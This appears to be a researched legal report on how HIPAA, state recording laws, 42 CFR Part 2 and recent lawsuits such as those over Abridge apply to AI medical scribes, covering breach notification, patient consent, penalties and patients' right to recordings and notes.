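The exclusions are unlikely to apply because, even if the engineer copied the files in good faith, the folder exposed them to people outside the company, who could have kept copies. The vendor and the clinic therefore have to assess the four factors.

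The recordings contain names, diagnoses and voices, so the first factor weighs heavily against the clinic. The second depends on who opened the folder. Another clinic that found it by accident would have a duty of confidentiality, but an unknown internet visitor would not. On the fourth factor, closing the folder stops further access but does not retrieve anything already downloaded.

The third factor probably decides the case, because the rule requires the clinic to notify each patient whose PHI was accessed or is reasonably believed to have been accessed. The number of letters the clinic has to send therefore depends on the vendor's logs.

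| What the logs show | Likely result |
|---|---|
| They are complete, and no outsider opened a file | The vendor may be able to show a low probability of compromise. It documents its assessment, and the clinic may not need to notify anyone |
| They are complete, and an unknown visitor downloaded 212 files | The clinic notifies 212 patients and reports to HHS after the end of the year |
| They are missing or incomplete | The clinic notifies all 640 patients, HHS and prominent media in Oregon |

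Encryption would change the result only if visitors to the folder could not read the files. Many cloud services encrypt stored files but automatically decrypt them for anyone with permission to open them, and here everyone had permission. If the engineer had separately encrypted the recordings to the standard HHS specifies and kept the key elsewhere, the vendor would not have to notify the clinic under this rule. It might still have to report the event as a security incident under its agreement.

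### Breaches at transcription and AI companies

The largest breach at a transcription company came to light in 2023 at Perry Johnson & Associates, which transcribed medical dictation for hospitals. *Medical Transcription Service Data Breach Impacts Multiple Health Systems* reports that it affected nearly 9 million people, including patients of Northwell Health in New York and Cook County Health in Illinois. A breach at an AI scribe vendor with hundreds of hospital customers could likewise expose patients from many hospitals at once, and the vendor may hold the whole conversation, whereas a dictation company held only the doctor's summary.

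OCR does not appear to have announced a penalty or settlement over an AI scribe, so the nearest guides are its cases against other vendors. In March 2026, HHS announced a settlement with MMG Fusion, whose software dental practices use to communicate with patients, over a breach that affected 15 million people (HHS, 2026). McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* reports that patients' information ended up on the dark web. OCR found that MMG had disclosed PHI impermissibly, had not conducted an accurate and thorough risk analysis, and had not told the affected providers about the breach.

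The incident occurred in December 2020, and OCR opened its investigation in 2023. Saul Ewing's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach* describes a settlement that requires MMG to complete a risk analysis, submit its policies to HHS for approval, train its staff and file annual reports. A dental practice or clinic cannot warn its patients about a breach that its vendor hides, so it has good reason to ask for access to the vendor's logs before a breach occurs.

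In another recent breach, notice took 54 days. FOX 4's *Sensitive patient health information leaked in Texas third-party software breach* reports that someone gained unauthorized access on 12 November 2025 to documents at Doctor Alliance, which runs a portal for exchanging signed patient documents. The home health company Amedisys received notice on 5 January 2026. That delay could be within the limit even if Doctor Alliance discovered the breach on the first day.

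It is less clear whether Xsolis, an AI company that helps hospitals coordinate care, met its deadlines. Xsolis noticed unauthorized activity on 22 January 2026, two days after a phishing attack, according to Paubox's *Xsolis announces breach impacting 1.4 million* (2026). Awesome Capital's *1.4 million patients, 7 health systems caught in AI company data breach* (2026) reports that Xsolis told HHS on 5 June that the breach had affected 1.4 million people, including Mayo Clinic patients. That was 134 days after it noticed the activity. Whether it met its deadlines depends on when it knew, or should have known, that the attacker had taken patient information, and on when it told the hospitals.

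One reported incident resembles the open folder. Hackers who broke into Lena Health, an AI "digital helper" used by some Houston Methodist patients, boasted that it had kept the complete PHI of 2,134 people unencrypted in publicly accessible cloud storage. *AI "digital helper" Lena Health breach* shows that they later gave a fuller account of how they got in, so the boast is weak evidence of what the company did wrong. The group also said it targets AI start-ups that hold data on vulnerable people, a description that would fit a small scribe vendor.

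### What OCR can charge

OCR's fines depend on how much the organization was at fault. The amounts below come from eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*, except for the last column. Willful neglect means a conscious or reckless failure to follow the rules.

| Level of fault | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Yearly cap in the regulation | Yearly cap under the 2019 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
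| Did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $100,000 |
| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $250,000 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

The regulation's amounts apply to penalties HHS has assessed since 28 January 2026. Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026* reports that the White House budget office cancelled the next inflation adjustment, so these amounts remain current.

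The figures in the last column come from Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026) and are not adjusted for inflation. In April 2019 HHS announced that it would use its discretion to apply much lower yearly caps to most violations, but it has never added those caps to the regulation. Mercer calls the omission curious and asks for clarification.

If OCR found reasonable cause in the case of the open folder and counted each of the 640 patients as a separate violation, the minimum penalty of $1,461 each would total $935,040. That is well within the regulation's cap, but the 2019 policy would limit the total to $100,000 before inflation. Both caps apply to violations of an identical provision in one calendar year, so a vendor that had also skipped its risk analysis and failed to tell the clinic about the breach would have violated other provisions, each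 with its own cap.

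## When patients must be told, asked or give written authorization

HIPAA does not require a clinic to ask patients before an AI scribe records their visits and drafts the notes. State recording laws require many clinics to ask anyway. HIPAA does require the patient's signed authorization for some other uses of a recording.

### What HIPAA requires for ordinary use

A covered provider may use and disclose PHI for treatment, payment and health care operations without the patient's permission. The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations* treats an AI scribe's work as part of operations and concludes that HIPAA requires no consent if the provider has a proper business associate agreement with the vendor.

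The rule HHS published in December 2000 would have required most providers to get written consent before using PHI, even for treatment. A pharmacist could not have started filling a prescription that a doctor phoned in until the patient had signed a form. HHS made consent optional in August 2002, before providers had to comply. Under HIPAA, a clinic can still ask for consent and design its own process for doing so. A patient can ask the clinic not to use a scribe, under HIPAA's right to request restrictions, but the clinic can usually refuse.

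The clinic must give patients a notice of privacy practices. Under the rule in force in December 2026, the notice must describe the uses of health information for treatment, payment and operations, with at least one example of each, and the other purposes HIPAA allows without authorization. It must also explain the patient's rights, the clinic's duties and how to complain. If a state law limits a use more strictly than HIPAA, the notice must reflect that law. The notice does not have to mention AI or name the vendor.

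A clinic that treats patients directly must provide the notice by the first visit and try in good faith to get a written acknowledgment. Ruth's signature shows that she received the notice, not that she agreed to anything in it. Clinics should check whether the January 2027 amendments to the Privacy Rule change these requirements.

| | Notice of privacy practices | Consent to record | HIPAA authorization |
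|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | HIPAA | State recording law or the clinic's own policy | HIPAA |
| Timing | By the first visit | Before recording starts | Before the use or disclosure |
| Form | A written document from the clinic | Often spoken | A specific form that the patient signs |
| Example | The clinic gives Ruth a leaflet at registration | Dr Osei asks Ruth and Karen whether the scribe may listen | Ruth lets the vendor train a general model on her recording |
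| If the patient says no | The clinic may still use PHI for her care | The doctor leaves the scribe off where the law requires consent | The clinic may not send the recording for that purpose |

### One party or everyone

HIPAA overrides state laws that conflict with it but leaves stricter state privacy laws in place. A state recording law rarely conflicts with HIPAA, because a clinic can obey both by asking patients for permission before recording.

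In some states, only one participant has to consent to recording a conversation, and the clinician counts as a participant. CHCANYS (2026), which represents community health centers in New York, advises that the clinician's consent satisfies that state's rule. A New York clinic may therefore need consent to record from its clinicians but not from its patients. CHCANYS suggests that health centers get blanket consent from each clinician during onboarding or annual training.

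Other states require everyone's consent. The law firm McDermott's *All About AI Scribes* counts more than a dozen of them and recommends getting any required consent each time a clinician uses the scribe. It also advises asking family members in the room for their consent.

Oregon, where Ruth's visit takes place, instead requires everyone in a face-to-face conversation to be "specifically informed" that someone is recording. Dr Osei must therefore tell both Ruth and Karen about the scribe before turning it on in the examination room. If the visit took place by telephone, Oregon law would require only one party's consent, which could be the doctor's own.

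Recording calls between states is riskier. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's all-party consent rule to calls that a brokerage's Atlanta office recorded with clients in California, even though Georgia required only one party's consent. A New York doctor who treats a Californian by video should therefore ask for the patient's consent before recording.

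*States Adopt Varied AI Scribe Laws*, published in JUCM, a journal for urgent care clinicians, reports that few state policies specifically address AI scribes. Texas and Utah have broader laws on disclosing AI use, while Maine and Arizona have laws covering areas such as behavioral health.

The doctrine of informed consent probably adds no legal duty to tell patients about the scribe. Gerke and Simon (2025) point out in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* that the doctrine typically covers medical procedures and treatments, whereas a scribe only documents them. They think doctors' ethical duty to explain the software is probably broader than any legal duty.

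### California's consent guide

The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) explains how clinics can comply with one of the stricter state laws. The center receives federal and state funding, but its guide is neither official policy nor legal advice.

The guide tells clinicians to get explicit consent before recording, at every visit, from everyone in the room or on the call. Spoken consent is enough if the clinician notes it in the chart, but neither a waiting-room sign nor HIPAA compliance is a substitute for consent. Patients must be able to refuse. As good practice, the guide adds that refusing should carry no penalty and that the clinician should stop recording immediately if anyone withdraws consent. It does not explain what happens to the audio already recorded, so a clinic should settle that with its vendor beforehand.

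The center's sample script tells patients that "a secure AI tool" listens, makes an audio recording and drafts a note, that the doctor reviews the note, and that refusing will not affect that day's care. It does not tell them that an outside company receives the recording or how long that company keeps it.

That omission could matter in court. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit over an AI voice agent that answered calls to a Chipotle restaurant. The caller heard that the call "will be recorded", but argues that this gave her no notice that a separate AI company would use the conversation for its own purposes. A clinic could reduce this risk by adding two sentences to its script: "The recording goes to a company called [name], which works for us. It deletes the recording after 30 days." The clinic would need to confirm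 that both sentences are true and mention any use for training.

UC Davis Medical Center requires staff to get explicit consent from everyone present and prohibits using the scribe for abortion, contraception, fertility or gender-affirming care, according to *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* (Wright, Seaters and DeLemos, 2026). If one of those subjects comes up during a visit, the clinician must stop the recording. Wright and colleagues attribute the ban to state law, but the law as they describe it requires record systems to have privacy controls and limit data sharing for such care. Banning scribes for this care is a cautious way to comply, and other clinics may read the law differently.

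### How freely patients agree

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5 per cent of patients refused an AI scribe when clinics used standard forms of notice, such as signs or a spoken explanation.

The figure may mean that patients are comfortable with the software. But people who never noticed a sign had no reason to refuse, and others may have felt unable to. Gerke and Simon describe a hypothetical patient who wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms and declines to be recorded. A medical assistant says that most patients agree, and the doctor says the practice relies on the software and asks whether there is "something specific" to worry about. The patient gives in but never raises the subject. A court might accept that consent, but the doctor has lost information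 that could explain the patient's symptoms.

Gerke and Simon recommend a short video on the benefits and risks, staff who can answer questions, and a workable way to run the visit without the scribe. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, wants consent to be separate from other registration paperwork and wants patients to be able to withdraw it. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she told a newspaper in comments that EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026) reproduces.

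At UC Davis, 15 nurse practitioners and physician assistants used an AI scribe in 66.7 per cent of 8,100 visits during a pilot. Nobody recorded why they left it off in the rest, so the figure does not show how often patients refused. A clinic could log refusals by clinician to help it judge whether patients feel free to decline. A doctor with no refusals in a thousand visits may not be asking patients for permission.

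### The lawsuits over Abridge

Patients have sued several health systems that use the scribe Abridge, including Dayton Children's Hospital in the training case that Van Alstin reported. The three suits below mainly concern consent to recording.

**Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare.** Jose Saucedo filed this proposed class action in San Diego Superior Court in late November 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). He says he learned from the notes of his July appointment that it had been recorded. He alleges that Abridge automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", when neither had happened (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). He also says the clinic apologized and told him that the file could stay on the vendor's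 servers for about a month.

Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and an order that stops Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. He estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. The case was pending in December 2025, when both sides declined to comment.

If the allegation about the charts is true, the statement in them would be poor evidence for Sharp, because the software would have added it whether or not anyone asked the patient. The California guide also recommends a sentence for the chart, but a clinician should enter it only after the patient has answered. If a template inserts it automatically and nobody asked the patient, the clinic has a false record as well as no consent.

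Three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in Northern California on 8 April 2026. Their complaint, Potter Handy's *Washington v. Sutter Health* (2026), alleges that neither system had a standard procedure for getting everyone's consent, required clinicians to use a script or gave patients a reliable signal that recording was under way. It also alleges "upon information and belief", meaning without asserting direct knowledge, that Abridge could use the recordings for quality checks and to improve its models.

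The patients rely on California's recording law, its medical confidentiality law, its unfair competition law, the common-law claim of intrusion upon seclusion and the federal Wiretap Act. They want the health systems to delete unlawfully obtained recordings and get consent in future. A Sutter spokesperson told The HIPAA Journal that the organization carefully evaluates its technology and follows applicable laws. The suit was at the complaint stage when The HIPAA Journal described it.

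The class action that O'Brien reported on 5 November 2026, shortly after it began, concerns Abridge at Allegheny Health Network, a Pittsburgh hospital system owned by Highmark Health. Pennsylvania's wiretapping law generally requires everyone's consent to record a private conversation, so a doctor's agreement alone would not be enough.

The potential damages are large because some of these laws set a fixed amount that does not depend on proof of financial loss. The Washington complaint lists:

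- $5,000 per violation of California's recording law, or three times the actual damages if that is more
- $1,000 for each negligent release of medical information
- up to $10,000 per person under the federal Wiretap Act, or more if the violation lasted over 100 days or actual losses and profits were higher

A health system that recorded 100,000 patients once each could owe $500 million at $5,000 per recording, but only if a court let the case proceed as a class action and found that the health system had broken the law.

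The medical confidentiality claims in the Sharp and Sutter cases depend on the patients' argument that the provider needed written authorization to send audio to Abridge. But California's law lets providers disclose information to companies that process medical data or provide administrative services for them. The California guide likewise concludes that a clinic doesn't need written consent when it uses the scribe only to document care. The health systems therefore have a reasonable defense if Abridge only drafted notes, and a weaker one if it also used identifiable recordings to improve its product.

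### Whether the vendor is an extension of the provider

Vendors of AI scribes often argue that they are only an extension of the customer, like a rented tape recorder. On this view, they are not outsiders listening to the doctor and patient, because they have no independent interest in what is said.

California judges have used two tests for this argument. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a judge accepted it because the vendor stored data for its customer and had not used the data for itself. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked whether the vendor could use the data for its own purposes, even if it had not. The second test is harder for an AI company to pass, because recordings are useful for training.

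Bleicher and Landis explain that the caller in the Chipotle case cites the AI company's privacy policy, which describes using conversations to improve the company's services, as evidence that the company is a third party. A scribe vendor that only drafts notes can cite its business associate agreement as evidence that it works for the provider, but a clause that lets it use recordings to improve its products would undermine that argument.

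Even a successful extension defense may not protect the clinic, because it applies only to the part of California's law that prohibits outsiders from intercepting communications. Section 632 separately prohibits anyone, including a participant, from recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. A doctor who secretly recorded a patient with a tape recorder could break that law with no vendor involved. The Sutter patients' main claim relies on Section 632, so arguing that Abridge is like a tape recorder would not rebut it.

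### How a HIPAA violation can enter a wiretap case

Congress gave HHS the power to enforce HIPAA and, in 2009, extended it to state attorneys general. Federal appeals courts have held that patients cannot sue under the law. A patient could complain to HHS's Office for Civil Rights about an unlawful recording, but any penalty would not normally go to the patient.

The federal Wiretap Act does allow private suits. It normally accepts one party's consent, so a doctor's agreement to use the scribe would defeat the claim. But the consent does not count if someone intercepts the conversation "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act", as the National Law Review quotes the law. Lawyers call this the crime-or-tort exception, and patients use it to bring HIPAA into the case in four steps:

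1. The provider recorded or intercepted the patient's communication.
2. It did so in order to disclose the patient's health information to another company.
3. That disclosure violated HIPAA, which makes it a crime to knowingly obtain or disclose identifiable health information in violation of its rules.
4. The provider's own consent therefore does not protect it.

Prosecutors do use HIPAA's criminal provision, but the best-known cases involve conduct unlike a clinic's routine use of software. The North Carolina Bar Association's *Criminal Consequences for Violations of Patient Privacy* describes the case of Trent Russell, a worker at an organ donation nonprofit who wrongfully obtained a patient's records from a hospital system. An appeals court upheld his conviction and 24-month sentence in April 2026.

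Most cases that test the four-step argument concern tracking software on hospital websites, and judges disagree about the second step. In *Stein v. Edward-Elmhurst Health*, an Illinois hospital system argued that it shared patients' data with Meta to make money, not to commit a crime. The trial judge rejected that argument in February 2025, according to Darrow's *Federal Wiretap Act and the Crime-Tort Exception*. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Health System Is Stuck With Website User Tracking Claim* (2026) reports that in March 2026 another Illinois federal court revived a similar claim against Culbertson Memorial Hospital, based on an alleged HIPAA violation.

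Massachusetts judges have sided with hospitals on the Federal Wiretap Act's crime-tort exception. In *Goulart v. Cape Cod Healthcare*, the judge held that the exception does not apply when a hospital collects browsing data for commercial purposes, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court Clarifies Federal Wiretap Act's Crime-Tort Exception* (2025). In March 2026, the judge in *Progin v. UMass Memorial Health Care* required a heightened level of intent, according to Inside Class Actions' *Another Federal Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026).

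Two appeals could clarify the law. In the First Circuit, judges questioned Cape Cod Healthcare's lawyer skeptically in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Purpose’ Targeted by First Circuit in Wiretapping Oral Argument* (2026). In the Seventh Circuit, the American Hospital Association (2026) has urged the court to reverse the Stein ruling, while EPIC (2026) asked it in August to apply the exception to the hospital's conduct. Until those courts rule, the result may depend on where the patient sues and, according to WilmerHale's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), on how closely the complaint ties the interception to a specific violation of law.

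The argument is harder to make against an ordinary AI scribe because the vendor usually has a business associate agreement with the clinic. With that agreement, sending the vendor audio does not by itself violate HIPAA, so the argument's third step fails. Website trackers, by contrast, can send patient data to an advertising company that has no such agreement with the hospital. The argument is stronger if the clinic used a consumer app without an agreement, or recorded visits partly to supply a vendor with identifiable training data. Even then, the clinic could reply that it used the scribe to produce a clinical note.

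The Sutter patients do not allege a HIPAA violation or plead the exception in their Wiretap Act claim. Unless they amend the complaint, the clinicians' own consent could defeat that claim while leaving the state claims in place.

A narrow consent form may not cover other uses of a recording. Gerke and Simon describe *US v. Hollern*, in which patients signed forms that let a chiropractor record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and was convicted under the Wiretap Act. Using recordings for a scribe's quality checks is far less objectionable, but a patient who agrees to a recording "for your medical note" has not clearly agreed to anything else.

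Another defense worked in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, where a dental patient claimed that RingCentral's AI eavesdropped on her calls to the clinic (opinion, US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois). The software allegedly produced transcripts, summaries and an analysis of callers' emotions (Holland & Knight, 2026). The judge agreed that secret listening was an injury the patient could sue over, but dismissed the claim because the Wiretap Act exempts some activity in the ordinary course of business. The judge dismissed the case again on 24 July 2026, according to Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*. The exemption covers telephone equipment and communications providers, so it would be harder to apply to a scribe that records through a microphone in an examination room.

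### Therapy sessions and psychotherapy notes

A therapist who uses an AI scribe has the same HIPAA permissions as other providers for ordinary progress notes, but state rules can be stricter. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* describes a New Mexico rule, in force since November 2025, that requires counselors and therapists who use AI to address issues including informed consent, confidentiality, human oversight and the client's ability to opt out. In a state that requires everyone's consent to a recording, a therapist cannot record a group session if one member refuses.

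HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which most providers cannot use or disclose without a signed authorization, even for many treatment and operations purposes. The term is narrower than it sounds. It means notes in which a mental health professional documents or analyzes what people said in counseling, whether the session involved one client, a family or a group. The notes can be in any medium, but the professional must keep them apart from the rest of the patient's record. The definition excludes:

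- prescriptions and medication monitoring
- session start and stop times
- the type and frequency of treatment
- results of clinical tests
- any summary of the diagnosis, functional status, treatment plan, symptoms, prognosis or progress

The records of a therapy session fit that definition to different degrees:

| Record | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Draft progress note in the main chart | Not psychotherapy notes: it is not separate, and it mostly summarizes excluded subjects |
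| Transcript attached to the chart | Not psychotherapy notes, because it is not separate |
| Audio or transcript that the therapist keeps in a separate, restricted file | Arguable |
| Therapist's own reflections in a separate file | Psychotherapy notes, apart from any excluded details |

A separate transcript could qualify for protection as psychotherapy notes because the definition covers notes in any medium, and a transcript documents the conversation more fully than handwriting could. But HHS describes psychotherapy notes as the therapist's personal notes, and a complete transcript made by software is not obviously personal or even a note. It will also contain details the definition excludes if the client and therapist discuss medication or test results. Copying the transcript to a separate folder would not remove those details or change the status of another copy in the chart.

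If a therapy transcript qualifies as psychotherapy notes, the therapist may need the client's signed authorization before a scribe vendor stores or processes it. HIPAA lets the person who wrote psychotherapy notes use them for treatment without authorization, but its exceptions do not clearly cover giving them to a vendor. The authorization must be separate from authorizations for other kinds of information.

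A therapist who wants this protection should turn off the scribe and write private reflections after the session in a file the scribe cannot read. If the scribe drafts the progress note, the therapist should check that the note leaves out details that belong only in the private file.

### Addiction-treatment records

A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, protects records of treatment for substance use disorders. It covers federally assisted programs that present themselves as providing such treatment, diagnosis or referral. Federal assistance includes Medicare participation and a federal registration to dispense controlled drugs, so many private programs qualify. In a general hospital, the rule covers specialized addiction units and staff whose main job is providing these services. It does not normally cover an ordinary family doctor's record of a patient mentioning heavy drinking.

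Unlike HIPAA, Part 2 generally requires written consent before a program discloses records for treatment, payment or operations. Since HHS amended the rule in 2024, a patient can sign one consent for all future disclosures for these purposes. Programs had until 16 February 2026 to comply with the amendments. The consent form must describe the information, the recipients and the purpose, and explain how the patient can revoke consent.

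A scribe vendor can often receive recordings without the patient's written consent. Part 2 lets a program share what is necessary with a "qualified service organization", a company that provides services such as data processing and agrees in writing to follow Part 2. The 2024 amendments added business associates of covered programs to that category. The exception covers the vendor's services to the program, so it would not justify using identifiable recordings to develop a product for other customers. An addiction clinic should check that its agreement with the vendor covers the companies that supply the speech recognition and the language model. It should also check that the agreement mentions Part 2, because a standard HIPAA agreement may not.

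Part 2 also has a category similar to psychotherapy notes, called substance use disorder counseling notes. A counselor must keep them separate from the rest of the record, and most uses require specific written consent. A transcript would be hard to fit within that definition for the same reasons it is hard to classify as psychotherapy notes.

Part 2's strongest protection prohibits using a patient's records, or testimony about their contents, against the patient in civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceedings unless the patient consents in writing or a court issues an order under special procedures. A patient's consent for treatment, payment and operations does not cover this use, and the program cannot combine the two consents on one form. If a patient tells an addiction counselor about buying drugs, the scribe may record the admission word for word. A prosecutor could not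 obtain that recording with an ordinary subpoena alone, and the vendor must resist such a demand in court if necessary.

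## Whether patients can obtain the recording or the draft note

Patients may want the recording of a visit to remember what the doctor advised or to show that the note is wrong. HIPAA gives them a right to copies of many records, clearly including the signed note. Whether they have a right to the audio is unsettled. The case for a right to the draft note or the transcript is stronger than for the audio but weaker than for the signed note.

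### What the right of access covers

Patients have a right to inspect and copy the PHI about them in a "designated record set". Under the eCFR definition, a provider's set includes its medical and billing records about individuals, plus any other records it uses, "in whole or in part", to make decisions about individuals. Any item of information that contains PHI can be a record, so a sound file can be one. The definition also covers records that someone else keeps for the provider, so a file stored only on the vendor's servers can be part of the set.

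The right of access lasts as long as the information stays in the designated record set. The provider must supply the information in the format the patient asks for if it can readily do so. Patients have no right to see psychotherapy notes or information compiled for a lawsuit. A provider can refuse access in a few other situations, such as when a health professional judges that access is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety. The provider must explain a refusal in writing.

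OCR enforces patients' right of access more actively than most other HIPAA rights. Quarles' *Summer May Be Winding Down, But the HIPAA Right of Access Initiative* (2026) reports 55 enforcement actions since OCR began a campaign on patient access in 2019. The latest was a settlement with Azul Vision in August 2026.

### The right applied to each record

| Record from Ruth's visit | Likely position | What could change it |
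|---|---|---|
| Signed note | Ruth can have a copy | One of the limited grounds for refusal |
| Unsigned draft | Arguable | Staff act on it, or the chart keeps it as an earlier version |
| Transcript | Arguable | The clinic attaches it to the chart, or Dr Osei consults it |
| Audio | Disputed; the weakest claim if nobody replays it | Doctors replay recordings to check clinical facts |

While a draft waits in the chart for a signature, other staff may read it. If a nurse books a scan based on the draft, the clinic has used it to make a decision about Ruth. Once Dr Osei signs a corrected version, the clinic can argue that the draft was only a step toward the medical record. The clinic can most easily exclude a draft from the records Ruth can obtain if it stayed in a separate web application and nobody opened it again.

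A transcript attached to the chart is probably part of the medical record. If it stays in the scribe's own application, its status depends on how people use it. If a doctor checks it to see which dose the patient said she takes, and then changes the prescription, the doctor has used it to decide on her treatment.

### The dispute over audio

The argument for access relies on the words "in part". The software writes the note from the audio, and doctors treat the patient on the basis of the note, so the clinic has used the audio in part to make decisions. The objection is that this reading would cover almost anything that contributes to a note. Doctors decide on treatment from what they hear in the room and read in the chart, and most never play the recording.

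The definition depends on how the clinic uses a record and makes no exception for temporary ones. This weakens the argument that audio is only a temporary aid, like a dictation tape, which the clinic no longer needs once the note exists. A clinic that keeps audio for a year so that doctors can replay it will also have trouble calling it temporary.

HHS has not addressed AI scribes directly, but its older guidance on oral communications covers recordings. Under that guidance, providers don't have to record conversations or keep recordings after transcribing them. If they do keep recordings and use them to make decisions about a patient, the recordings may belong to the designated record set. HHS gives the example of a health plan that tapes calls to an advice line, which need not give members the tapes if it keeps them only to review customer service.

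Two other passages in HHS guidance help patients. Under one, a category of records can qualify if the provider uses it to make decisions about any individuals, even if it hasn't used the requesting patient's record that way. If the clinic's doctors regularly replay recordings to settle doubts about symptoms or doses, Ruth could claim hers even though Dr Osei never opened it. Under the other, patients who ask a laboratory for a genetic test can have the underlying data as well as the finished report. A patient might compare the audio to that data, but a laboratory interprets its data to reach a result, while a doctor can write a note without the recording.

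Under this guidance, the right of access probably covers audio that doctors consult for clinical facts, but not audio that nobody replays and the vendor soon deletes. A clinic can avoid the dispute by giving the patient the recording, because HIPAA lets providers give patients their own PHI even when the right of access doesn't cover it.

### Gail Renee Raphael's request

A Washington State court has considered a patient's request for scribe audio. Gail Renee Raphael wanted the recording of a telehealth visit with her doctor at The Vancouver Clinic, which had used DAX. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* dates the visit to March 2026. Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that Raphael and her doctor discussed the doctor's unsuccessful attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and that at the end the doctor told Raphael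 she was withdrawing as her physician. Raphael sued in Clark County Superior Court and sought a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues.

Washington's Uniform Health Care Information Act gives patients a right to their recorded health information, except information that the provider reasonably concludes was compiled and is used "solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes". The clinic argued that it used the recording only for administrative purposes.

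The judge agreed on 7 August. He or she took "administrative purpose" in its ordinary sense, "for the internal operation or use of an institution", and found that helping a doctor prepare the written record qualifies. The clinic therefore did not have to release the recording under the state act.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which published Henry's article, had supported the clinic in a brief with Washington's medical and hospital associations. The groups compared the recording to dictation and handwritten notes, describing all three as temporary tools for producing the final note. They argued that only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgment.

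That last claim is open to question, because doctors voice their judgment during visits, and some do so more when using a scribe. The Toronto doctors interviewed by Huang and colleagues said they explained their clinical reasoning aloud so that the patient could follow it and the software could pick it up. In Raphael's case, the recording also captured the doctor ending their relationship, and a short clinical note might give few details of that conversation.

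The result could differ in other cases because of the word "solely". If a doctor replays the audio to decide on treatment, or the vendor keeps it to develop a product, the clinic will find it harder to show that the recording has only an administrative purpose.

The decision comes from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it, even in Washington. A ruling on a preliminary injunction also normally leaves the rest of a lawsuit open. Henry reports no appeal.

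The ruling has little direct force under HIPAA. The judge applied the Washington act's exception for administrative purposes, and HIPAA's definition of the designated record set has no such exception. A state exception also cannot take away access that HIPAA grants, because HIPAA overrides conflicting state laws unless they give patients greater rights. If OCR decided that a clinic's recordings belonged to the designated record set, the clinic could not refuse a request by citing the Washington act. A clinic can still use the judge's reasoning to argue that it uses audio to prepare paperwork and not to make decisions about patients.

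### The Privacy Rule amendments of November 2026

HHS's latest amendments to the Privacy Rule will shorten the wait for any record that patients have a right to see. They take effect on 19 January 2027. Providers must comply within 180 days of that date, according to Pennic (2026) in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, an investment newsletter, gives the deadline as 19 July 2027. HIPAA Path's *15-Day HIPAA Access Deadline*, a checklist for compliance staff, gives 17 July, so a clinic that is ready by then will meet either deadline.

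Until the amended rule's compliance date, a provider has 30 calendar days to act on a patient's request for records and can take one 30-day extension. Under the amended rule, it must act as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days. It can take one extension of up to 30 days, but before the first 15 days are up it must send the patient a written explanation of the delay and a completion date. If a patient asks for records on 2 August 2027, the provider must respond by 17 August, or by 16 September with an extension.

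Texas Dentists for Medicaid Reform (2026) notes in *Final HIPAA Privacy Rule affects dental practices’ records access requirements* that stricter state deadlines still apply. Washington's act allows up to 15 working days, about three weeks, so HIPAA's deadline will usually be earlier there from July 2027.

The shorter period could be difficult for a clinic whose vendor holds the files. HIPAA Path warns that the deadline does not pause while the clinic waits for them. If the vendor takes ten days to find a transcript, the clinic has five left to check and send it. The checklist advises clinics to agree a response time with each business associate. It adds that an agreement signed before 19 November 2026 that meets the current rules can remain in place until 18 January 2028, or until the parties renew or change it on or after 17 July 2027, if that is sooner. Changing it between 18 January and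 17 July 2027 forfeits the extra time.

According to Gayed, providers may not charge patients to inspect records in person or to view or download them through an online portal or health app. For other copies, they may charge only for the labor of copying, supplies, postage and any summary the patient has agreed to, and they must post their fees. They also may not require burdensome proof of identity when a simpler check is practicable. A clinic that offers audio recordings should not make Ruth appear in person with a notarized form if she can confirm her identity by logging in.

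The amendments also remove the requirement that clinics seek a signed acknowledgment of their privacy notice, though clinics must still provide the notice. Clinics can now share PHI with social services agencies and community organizations to coordinate a patient's care without the patient's authorization. A clinic arranging help at home for Ruth could send the agency the relevant part of her note, but a full transcript would probably be more than the agency needs.

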